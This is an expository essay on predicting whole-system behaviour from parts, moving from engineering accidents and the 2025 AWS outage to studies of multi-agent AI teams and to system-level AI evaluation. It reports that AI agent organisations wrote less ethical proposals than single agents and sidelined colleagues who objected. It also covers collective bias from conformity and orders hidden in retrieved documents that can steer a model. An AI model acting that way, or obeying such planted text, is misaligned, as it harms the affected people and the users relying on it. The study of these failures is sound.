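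The reliability of a component can conflict with the safety of the system. Operators who ignore their written procedures are unreliable, but doing so has sometimes prevented accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators contributed to the accident by following their training.

Three Mile Island also led the sociologist Charles Perrow to a more pessimistic theory. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), Perrow attributes accidents to two features of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves no time to recover. In a system with both, small independent failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Perrow calls such accidents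 normal, and concludes that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

His argument relies heavily on the effects of redundancy, which means adding spare parts and safety devices. These add complexity, so they can cause accidents as well as prevent them. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant.

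Dulac and colleagues find the point about redundancy compelling but call the conclusion too pessimistic, because redundancy is one of the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also use less dangerous materials, simplify the design or loosen the coupling between components. They do not have to foresee every accident either, since a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

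Other researchers had cited complex organisations that have few accidents, such as US air traffic control, against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far apart. If so, Perrow correctly identified what makes accidents likely but underestimated how much can be done about it.

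In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins makes the standard criticism that the theory covers only a small category of accidents, defines its concepts badly and offers little to policymakers. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* adds that no accident-free record could refute the theory, because an accident could still happen later. Complexity and coupling are worth looking for in a design, but the cases fall well short of showing that they make accidents inevitable.

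### Mismatches between cloud systems

Single accidents don't show how common such failures are. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) looked for failures between separately maintained software systems in which neither system was faulty by its own specification. They read 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and found 11 such failures (20%). These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, and eight also damaged other services.

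In one Google incident, a monitoring tool that was no longer registered reported that the company's user identification system was using 0 resources. A second program, which sets quotas, treated the 0 as the expected load and cut the identification system's quota, causing an outage that affected YouTube and Gmail.

Public reports seldom give details of the code, so Tang and colleagues also studied seven open-source programs that companies commonly run together to store and process data. They randomly selected 360 issues whose titles or summaries named at least two of the programs, and found 120 failures of this kind among them. Because the search excluded issues that named only one program, this one-third share does not apply to all failures. The sample also overrepresents failures that people notice, such as crashes, which occurred in 89 of the 120 cases.

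Tang and colleagues describe a failure involving Spark, which processes large collections of data, and HDFS, which stores them. HDFS reports the size of a compressed file as −1, but Spark requires every file size to be zero or more, so any Spark job that reads compressed data fails. Each program is correct by its own rules. The developers fixed the problem by changing one line in Spark to accept any size of at least −1.

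The original bug report, Apache Spark's *Allow setting -1 as split size for InputFileBlock*, gives a more complicated account. Spark normally divides a file into pieces, each with a starting point and a length, so that many machines can work on it. For compressed files that couldn't be divided, a custom add-on for reading files returned a single piece that started at 0 and had a length of −1. The −1 came from this add-on, not from HDFS. The same jobs ran in versions of Spark before 2.2, which didn't check the length, and failed only after a programmer added a sensible-looking check to Spark.

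Both sides met their specifications only on a generous reading, because the report cites no written rule on whether a length may be negative. Someone could fairly call the add-on faulty, since nothing is −1 bytes long, but Spark's developers classed the problem as a bug in Spark. When the specification doesn't cover a case, which component is wrong depends partly on whose developers agree to change it. In all but one of the failures with a code fix, developers changed the program that made the request rather than the one that answered it.

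Integration tests could have caught many of these failures, but most cover components within one program. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests also ran another system that Spark depends on, and those used one fixed version of it. Tang and colleagues tested Spark together with Hive, a program that stores data in tables. They wrote 422 values through one interface, read them back through others, and found 15 discrepancies. In one, small whole numbers that a user had saved could not be read back. Developers acknowledged nine discrepancies but confirmed only two as bugs.

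The study also offers some support for reductionism. Connectors, the modules that link one program to another, made up less than 5% of the code but received more than half of the fixes. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* points out that an interface can itself count as a part of a system. Testers who treat connectors as parts therefore know where to look for faults.

Interaction failures were still common in a newer study of Kubernetes operators, which are programs that upgrade, repair and resize other applications in the cloud. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 412 failures of 13 operators. Faulty interactions caused 52% of them, about twice as many as bugs in the operators' internal logic. Half of the interaction failures took the managed application down completely.

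One operator for the PostgreSQL database failed three times at the same task, promoting a standby copy of the database when the main one stopped. It first promoted a copy that was still starting up, and the database went down. It later promoted a copy that had fallen behind, and data was lost. After that it chose a copy without the role that the database's settings required. Each failure revealed a condition for safe promotion that the developers had not known and that unit tests of the operator could not have uncovered.

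Gu and colleagues define interaction failures more broadly than Tang and colleagues, counting cases where the operator's code is simply wrong about the database. Their 52% therefore includes failures in which one component was faulty. Their remedy was also to test the systems together. They built a tool that runs operators with the applications they manage, and it found 86 new bugs in six widely used operators, 53 of which developers have confirmed. It also found 13 undocumented rules for managing the applications.

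### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service became unreachable in Northern Virginia, and many services that relied on it failed too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the cause in detail.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS updates these addresses automatically. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the others can carry on if one fails.

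Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to a list of endpoints, the names programs use to reach the service. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied. On 19 October one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
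|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then meets delays | | 9 |
| 2 | | Checks plan 50 and applies it everywhere | 50 |
| 3 | Applies plan 10 without checking again | Starts its clean-up | 10 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 10 as far too old | None |

The result of the check in step 1 was correct at the time but out of date by step 3. Deleting the plan in use removed every address for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

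That repair did not end the outage. AWS's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, uses a manager program that holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable, and EC2 can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to renew all the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

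Suppose such a manager handles 10 requests a second and a request expires after a minute. It clears a queue of 500 in 50 seconds, but only the first 600 requests in a queue of 5,000 succeed. If the manager still spends time on expired requests, the retries behind them will also expire, and it can stay busy indefinitely without making progress. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases by 5:28 a.m.

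The next system in line, which sends network settings to new virtual machines, then had a backlog until 10:36 a.m. Some new machines entered service before their settings arrived and failed their health checks, although the machines themselves were working. In response, an automatic safeguard took working capacity out of use, until engineers switched the safeguard off at 9:36 a.m. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., almost twelve hours after the DNS repair.

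In Perrow's terms, the services were tightly coupled through DynamoDB. The redundancy also contributed, because the race condition required two Enactors and AWS ran three to make the system more robust.

### Did every component work?

AWS attributes the outage to "a latent defect" in its DNS management system, specifically a latent race condition. It does not say that every component worked and only their interaction failed.

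Whether an Enactor was faulty depends on its specification. Both Enactors complied if the rule was "check once, then apply the plan", but the slow one broke the rule if it was "never replace a newer plan with an older one". AWS describes the check as ensuring that a plan is newer than the one before it, which suggests that the designers wanted the stricter rule. Peter Ladkin, in a 1999 report on classifying failures, argues that the same failure can count as a component failure or an interaction failure, depending on how the analyst divides the system. An analyst who treats the whole DNS management system as one component will find that it failed, while one who treats each Enactor as a component will find a bad interaction between two copies of the same program.

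Any of several changes would have prevented the loss of the addresses. The Enactor could check again when it writes, or the clean-up could refuse to delete a plan in use. Each change affects one component, so engineers could fix this interaction failure without redesigning the whole system. Tang and colleagues would probably not count this race among their mismatches, because the Enactors belong to one system.

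Other parts of the outage are better examples of components that worked and still did harm. The health checks correctly detected that some machines were not responding. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the account database if the database failed to respond. The database did respond, but with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

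### Deriving the race from the parts

Eleven days after the outage began, a programmer reproduced the race from AWS's published description (Younas, 2025, *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*). Younas wrote a simplified model with one Planner and two Enactors and ran it through Spin, a model checker. Such a tool starts from a system's initial state, follows every order in which the system's processes could take their steps, and tests whether a stated property holds in each state it reaches. Spin found a violation after storing 23,201 states, a very small number for a model checker. In the violation it found, the fast Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, the slow one applies plan 3, and the clean-up then deletes plan 3.

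This is strong evidence that the race could be derived from the parts. The model describes each component and how they connect, but contains no measurements of how they behave together. Unlike a covering array, a model checker tries every timing that the model allows. Deriving the race also took few resources.

But Younas acknowledges that he knew what to look for. The first property he checked was that the addresses must stay valid after an older plan has replaced a newer one, which nearly describes the accident. A model checker tests only the properties somebody gives it. Rushby describes how even a system with verified components and a verified design can fail because nobody thought to require a certain property, or because a third component disturbs two others that engineers had verified as a pair. He attributes all such cases to ignorance, and notes that the US aviation regulator certifies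 only complete aircraft and engines.

Choosing which property to check was probably not the main obstacle here. After rereading AWS's report, Younas tried a second property, that the plan in use must never be deleted, and Spin found essentially the same fault. An engineer could have written that rule when designing the clean-up, without imagining any particular accident.

Choosing what to leave out of the model is harder. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* translates Younas's model into TLA+, another language for checking designs. ChatGPT wrote the first version and treated everything an Enactor does as a single uninterrupted step, which made a race impossible. The race appeared once the blogger split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Someone who believed that Enactors always finish quickly might well have chosen the simpler model and concluded that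 the design was safe.

Amazon's engineers have used TLA+ since 2011, including on parts of DynamoDB, so the company already had the method. A cloud provider has a huge number of components, and each could be modelled together with many others, at several levels of detail. Younas had to examine only the few components that AWS had already named. His result shows that checking the right small model takes little work, but it is little evidence of how much work it takes to find that model in advance, which is probably most of the difficulty.

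### Deriving the overload

The overload that followed is harder to derive because it depends on quantities such as queue length and the time before a request expires, neither of which Younas's model includes. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale and is now adding tests of the lease manager's recovery.

*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) offers a partly reductionist way to find failures that keep themselves going. Its main example is an earlier AWS outage, on 30 July 2024. During a routine upgrade, a program that manages a group of servers moved data off some of them, and a bug sent too many small pieces of data to a few others. Those servers' status reports had to list every piece, and grew so large that they arrived late. The program then classified the servers as unhealthy, removed them and moved their data to other servers, whose reports also grew too large.

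A single test must meet many conditions at once to trigger the whole loop, and developers rarely think of such a test. Qian and colleagues look for the links separately. One test might show that losing a server overloads another, and a different test might show that an overloaded server gets removed. Their tool joins the two links into a loop. It found 15 new faults of this kind in five widely used systems, and developers have so far confirmed five of the faults. In the database HBase, it found a loop much like Amazon's, although none of HBase's existing tests met all the conditions for it.

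This result suggests that such failures can be detected without reproducing them in full, since each link came from a simpler test than the full failure would need. But these were integration tests that ran many components together, not unit tests. Joining links can also produce loops that could never happen, for example if one link needs a lightly loaded server and the next needs the same server to be busy. The tool guards against this only approximately, by comparing how the program reached the shared fault in the two tests.

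## Groups of people and groups of AI agents

Organisations are made up of people and, increasingly, AI agents. Tests can measure each member's abilities and values individually, but the results may not carry over to the group. Social scientists have studied for decades how far they do, and AI researchers have recently begun to test this by running the same models alone and together.

### Mild preferences, separate neighbourhoods

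In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which people with mild preferences end up sharply separated. People of two kinds live on a grid with some empty squares, and each person has up to eight neighbours on the surrounding squares. In the version below, people are content if at least half of their neighbours are of their own kind, so everyone would accept an evenly mixed neighbourhood. Anyone who is outnumbered moves to an empty square where they would be content.

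The grid holds six black and six white people, shown as circles, and four empty squares. Each check goes row by row from the top left. The first discontented person moves to the first suitable empty square, then the check starts again from the top.

| Start | After 3 moves | After 7 moves |
|---|---|---|
| ●○□● | ○○●● | ○○●● |
| ○●○□ | ○□□● | ○○●● |
| □○●○ | □○●○ | ○○●□ |
| ●□○● | ●□○● | □□□● |

At the start, all six white people are content and all six black people are outnumbered. The black person at the top left moves first, to the empty square in the top row, where two of the four neighbours are black. After a second black person moves to the right-hand side, a white person in the second row has four black neighbours out of seven and is no longer content, so this person moves too. After seven moves everyone is content, and the two groups live on opposite sides. The share of neighbouring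 pairs of the same colour has risen from 10 of 24 (42%) to 20 of 27 (74%).

The outcome depends on the starting arrangement. When the same twelve people start in a different arrangement, they stop after three moves, with 57% of neighbouring pairs alike. Large grids usually become strongly separated. In the version included with NetLogo, a free simulation program, people who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70% on average.

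The description of the parts is complete here, since anyone who knows the rule and the starting positions can work out the result by hand. But a survey of what residents want would be a poor guide to where they end up living. It is just as risky to infer from a separated city that its residents wanted separation. The model also doesn't show that mild preferences caused segregation in any real city, where laws, prices and discrimination have played a part.

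### More people on a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone then has more colleagues to coordinate with. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from ten people to twenty doubles the hours available but raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

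That count is a worst case. If the twenty people form four teams of five, with one link between each pair of teams, they need only 46 links, about as many as ten people who all talk to one another. Managers who divide staff this way rely on near decomposability.

Later studies support Brooks's claim about team size more than his claim about late projects. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. The fall was probably related to how quickly coordination needs grew. An earlier study of open-source projects found the opposite, and neither study was about rescuing late projects. Abdel-Hamid simulated a NASA software project in 1989 and found that adding people late always made the project more expensive but only sometimes made it later.

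### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

Psychologists have also asked whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, and whether this depends on how clever their members are. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, negotiated and made moral decisions. The first of two studies had 40 groups of three, which worked for up to five hours, and the second had 152 groups.

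Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for over 40% of the differences in their results. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with the intelligence of the smartest member (0.19). It correlated somewhat more strongly with members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

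Critics think the study understated the importance of members' ability. Three earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three further studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from more equal turn-taking.

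The largest analysis so far, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), lies between these positions. It combines 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and supports a general factor, which depended most on how the group worked together, then on individual skill and the mix of members. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) uses a dataset of the same size to divide the general factor into three parts, corresponding to memory, attention and reasoning. Individual skill therefore helps predict how well a group performs, and an employer can measure it before the group exists, but the best predictor can be measured only once people are working together.

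### Coding agents that have to cooperate

Groups of AI agents are easier to study than groups of people, because a researcher can run exact copies of one model alone and together as often as needed. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison to test whether agents can write software together. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to an open-source program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. In one condition, a single agent adds both features. In the other, two agents add one each in separate workspaces and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and run the tests for both features.

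With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded at about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given the same total work. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to each other. These messages reduced clashing edits, but banning them made no significant difference to the success rate. In one failure, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. The programmers of the hotel's booking system made much the same mistake when neither told the other what "end date" meant.

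On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, some of this fall would happen even if the agents didn't interfere with each other. With an 83% chance of getting each feature right, the chance of getting them all right is 69% for two features, 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured fall was steeper, so the agents probably did interfere with each other. The setting was also hard because neither agent could see the other's files, and people working like that might struggle too.

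Stronger models seem to lose less performance as teams grow. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how well agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while the small InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9% to 7.7%. Doing well alone does not guarantee doing well in a team. In *MECoBench* (2026), the InternVL3.5 models did well alone but poorly with a partner, while most other models did better with a second agent.

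### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team of agents uses more computation than one agent, so it might do better only because it makes more attempts. To account for this, He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, calculated how many independent agents could run on the tokens the team used. They compared the team with one such agent, with a majority vote among all of them, and with the share of questions that at least one of them got right. The third comparison is the most demanding, because no method of choosing among the independent answers can beat it. A team that beats it must have produced correct answers through what its members told each other.

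The table gives results for teams of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B.

| Task | Way of working | Team right | At least one independent agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions that all members see in full | Two rounds of debate | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| Decisions with the facts split between members | Two rounds of debate | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| Decisions with the facts split between members | Members forward their own facts | 95.9% | 64.9% |
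| Questions about more documents than one agent can read | Agents organise themselves | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| Questions about more documents than one agent can read | Three readers and one agent who combines their findings | 93.0% | 17.1% |

When every member had all the information, talking added nothing beyond what a vote would have provided. When the facts were split among members, the facts they all had pointed to a wrong answer, and members who argued for conclusions often misled each other. Members who only passed on their facts did slightly better than a single agent that had all the facts and an equal budget (94.2%). The team succeeded because its members together had everything they needed, but anyone who tested a single member would have predicted failure.

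He and colleagues also let identical agents transfer their allowance for reading messages to one another. In about a third of runs, the Qwen3.8-27B agents gave one member enough allowance to read every fact, and allowing transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%. Smaller Qwen models and GLM-4.5-Air never pooled their allowance this way, and gpt-oss-120b rarely did, so what copies of one model do together does not necessarily hold for copies of another.

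Teams can also waste the knowledge of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave four agents an exercise in which a group ranks 15 items for survival at sea. One agent received the coast guard's correct ranking and the reasons for it. Even when the researchers told the team who the expert was, the team's final ranking contained 59% more error than the expert's. The other agents tended to propose compromises between the expert's view and their own, and most teams did worse the more they did this. Compromising also protected teams against a saboteur by reducing the influence of its bad ranking.

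The survival exercise used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, some with newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of exam-like questions, and the results were better than the paper's title suggests. Teams that were not told which member was strongest scored within two points of their best member on four sets and ten points behind on the fifth. Teams told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five sets, for example by 36% to 29% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Each set had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be chance. In practice, nobody can tell a team which member is strongest on each question.

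### Can one agent's score predict whether a team will help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict when a team of AI agents does better than a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, keeping the tools, instructions and amount of computation the same. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. Teams whose agents did not communicate did 70.0% worse than a single agent at a planning task in which each step depends on the one before.

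Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from these results. Extra agents tend to help if a single agent succeeds at less than about 45% of the tasks, and to do harm if it succeeds at more. Their full equation explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best team design in 87% of the cases held back for testing. This is a success for predicting a team's performance from its parts, although the equation also uses measurements of how the teams worked.

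The rule did less well in a new setting. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested it on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model, in which a planner talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. They based the team's token limit on how many tokens the single agent used. Over about 7,950 conversations, the teams did 28 percentage points worse on average than the single agents. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the teams did 13 and 22 points worse.

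A fault in the team's design probably accounts for some of this. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change data were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi planned to fix the fault and repeat the experiment, but did not run the full repeat. The result is still useful to anyone about to build such a team, because the rule does not account for whether the members' interfaces work. The rule's statistical basis is also weak, because the interaction Kim and colleagues used to calculate the 45% threshold failed a stricter test in their own analysis.

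### Moral judgements in groups

AI developers train models to follow ethical guidelines and usually check them one at a time. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues compared six models alone and in discussion with one or two copies of themselves. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit many. Groups discussed each case for up to six rounds.

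In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups of models rated the harm as more acceptable than single models did. Their odds of giving a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high. All six models shifted, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. Human groups shift in a similar direction, apparently because they give more weight to consequences, but most of the models seemed instead to give less weight to moral rules or to become more impartial. The main comparison does not separate the effect of talking to others from the effect of thinking for longer, because the models that worked alone did not get the six rounds that groups did.

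In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) removed another possible cause by telling each model that it belonged to a group even when it answered alone. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated 90 moral statements alone and after four rounds of discussion in groups of six. For most models, the group's ratings differed from the individual ones, often moving towards the ends of the scale. The researchers conclude that individual results do not reliably predict the group's. That is a little too strong, because a tester could learn to predict a regular shift towards the extremes. The ratings were also unreliable to begin with, since many changed substantially when the researchers reworded a statement as its opposite and reversed the scale to match.

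Opinions about dilemmas may be a poor guide to what agents do at work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to Claude Opus 4.1, which worked either as a single agent or as an organisation of agents with different roles. Ten tasks were to write consultancy proposals based on real cases of corporate wrongdoing, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits from loans. The other two were to write software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In every task, the more profitable choice could conflict with the ethical one.

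The organisations' proposals were better for the business but less ethical than those of single agents, which scored 2.9 points higher on a 7-point ethics scale. Single agents also refused more often, but the difference was still 2.3 points after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also found the organisations' proposals less ethical. The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents that handled a narrow part of the work, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole, and when other agents objected, their colleagues ignored them and later left them out of the e-mails. This is close to what Wentworth predicted for organisations whose members can't see the whole.

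A newer model changed the result in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower an organisation's ethics score was than a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With news recommendations, the newer model behaved better both alone and in an organisation, so the gap between the two settings remained. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini mostly showed no gap, but this is not reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone and GPT-5 mini often failed to send its e-mails in the right format. Training single agents better can therefore help an organisation a great deal, but a developer would have to test the organisation to find out whether it did.

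### Biases that appear in a population

Agents can also develop shared habits that nobody chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model into a naming game. In each step, two random agents each choose one of ten letters, and both gain points if the letters match. Each agent remembers its last five games but is not told that it belongs to a population. With each of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population settled on a single letter.

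Some letters won far more often than others. For two of the models, agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters in their first choice, yet populations of those agents favored some letters over others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the game to two letters, which they could follow in detail. In the case they report most fully, with the letters M and Q, first choices were again about even. The bias appeared by the third choice, because agents reacted differently to equivalent memories. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had tried Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next only 45% of the time.

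The bias was already present in individual agents, but only in those with a memory, and the first test used agents without one. Testing a single agent with a range of invented memories would have revealed the bias. This is a case of missing information, which a better test of the component would have supplied.

Later studies varied the size of the population. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), interaction between agents could strengthen a model's own bias, create a new one or override the existing one, depending on the model and the size of the group. Above a certain size, the outcome matched a deterministic calculation, so large groups were easier to predict than small ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes agents' choices with two numbers, the pull of the majority and the agent's own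 leaning. For three models, including GPT-5 mini, the same kind of curve fitted agents' choices in populations from 20 to 500. As the populations grew, the majority's pull stayed the same or rose slightly, and the agents' own leaning tended to weaken.

### Predicting a population from one agent

Baumann and Starnini (2026) made the most successful prediction of a group's behavior from its members, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small Mistral model. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, decided whether to share it too, and decided again whenever that number rose.

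The researchers first measured one agent. For each post they asked the model 200 times whether it would share when m of the k accounts it followed had done so, and they did this for every relevant m and k. The share of "yes" answers is f(m, k). An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has usually had several chances to share, so its overall probability of having shared is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

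F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If the chances of sharing are 10%, 30% and 50% at the first, second and third sharing contact, the probability that the agent has shared by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 69%. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of how things spread on networks. For most posts and networks, the theory closely predicted how far a post would go and how many initial sharers it needed to take off.

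The prediction failed when it averaged over the number of contacts an agent had, because an agent's sharing depended on that number as well as on the fraction of contacts who shared. Agents that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while those that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that averaged this way usually overestimated how easily posts spread, but one missed the spread of a post that reached about 73% of the agents.

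Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the agreement is expected. Their agents have no memory, and everything that can influence a decision is in the prompt, so one agent can be measured completely. Even so, this took more than two million questions per post, while a single run of the whole network needs at most a few thousand. The measurements are worthwhile for someone who wants predictions for many networks, since they can be reused. Agents that remember past conversations and write freely to one another can face far more situations than any researcher could measure this way.

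## Testing an AI model and testing the system built on it

A model can behave differently in a product than in its tests, even when it works without other agents, because the product adds instructions, tools and people that the tests left out. The AI model is the trained network alone, while the AI system also includes its instructions, tools, memory, permissions, safeguards and users. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) makes almost the same distinction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines the system more broadly, to include a company's incentives, review procedures and purchasing.

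Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how the additions can change what happens.

| Part of the system | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Which requests the model accepts, and what it asks before answering |
| Documents it can consult | The facts available to the model, and any orders hidden in the text |
| Tools | A mistaken sentence can become a mistaken action, such as a deleted record |
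| Memory | An error or a planted falsehood in one conversation can affect later ones |
| Permissions | How much damage an action can do |
| Human review | Whether anyone catches an error, which depends on the reviewer's time, evidence and authority |

Improving the system in one respect can weaken it in another. Giving a model documents to draw on usually makes its answers more accurate, but it also lets anyone who can edit those documents add instructions for the model.

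Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is what the developer builds around them, such as instructions and tools, and C is the setting, including users and supervisors. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model. The first passes doctors' questions straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before recommending anything. A test of the model alone gives both hospitals the same score, so it can't show which gives safer advice about drug interactions.

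Knowing what a set of instructions does to one model may not help predict what it does to the next. This is a problem for a reductionist who accepts the argument so far and asks for S and C as well. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on three models, in 180 conversations. They found an interaction effect between the model and its instructions. Instructions to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score for doing so and had no measurable effect on another.

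### What a test of the model shows

Testing a model shows how the model responds to the tested inputs under the settings the tester chose. Bad results are a better guide to how the whole system will behave than good ones. If a model gives dangerous advice when asked directly, a product built on it probably will too, unless another part of the product prevents it. If the model refuses in the test, the product may still give the advice after a long conversation, or after the model reads a document containing instructions to give it.

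Many attempts to predict a system's behavior from tests of its model fail because information is missing. A model's score for truthful answers doesn't indicate which files a company will let it delete, or whether the employee who approves its work reads it first. Sometimes nobody has measured the relevant property at all. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 well-known tests of AI models and found that none measured whether an answer helps the user check it.

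Other inferences fail because developers can't test enough cases. A developer who has the model, the instructions and the tools can run them together, but can't run every conversation. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one action out of 10,000, independently each time. A test of 1,000 single actions has only about a 10% chance of finding a mistake. An agent that takes 2,000 actions to finish a job has an 18% chance of making at least one. The risk for the whole job is easy to calculate from the rate per action, but measuring a per-action rate this small accurately takes tens of thousands of trials.

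An agent's mistakes during a long task are often not independent, so the error rate for single actions is the wrong number to measure. For example, an agent may behave well for hours and go wrong only after every permitted approach has failed.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose a company can choose among five models, five sets of tools, five levels of permission and five sets of instructions. That makes 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, configurations. The options for any two of these choices can be combined in 25 ways, so covering every pair of options takes at least 25 tests. With a covering array, 25 tests are enough, and 125 cover every combination of three options. If the company adds five options for memory and five for document search, the number of configurations rises to 15,625, but 25 tests still cover every pair and 125 every triple.

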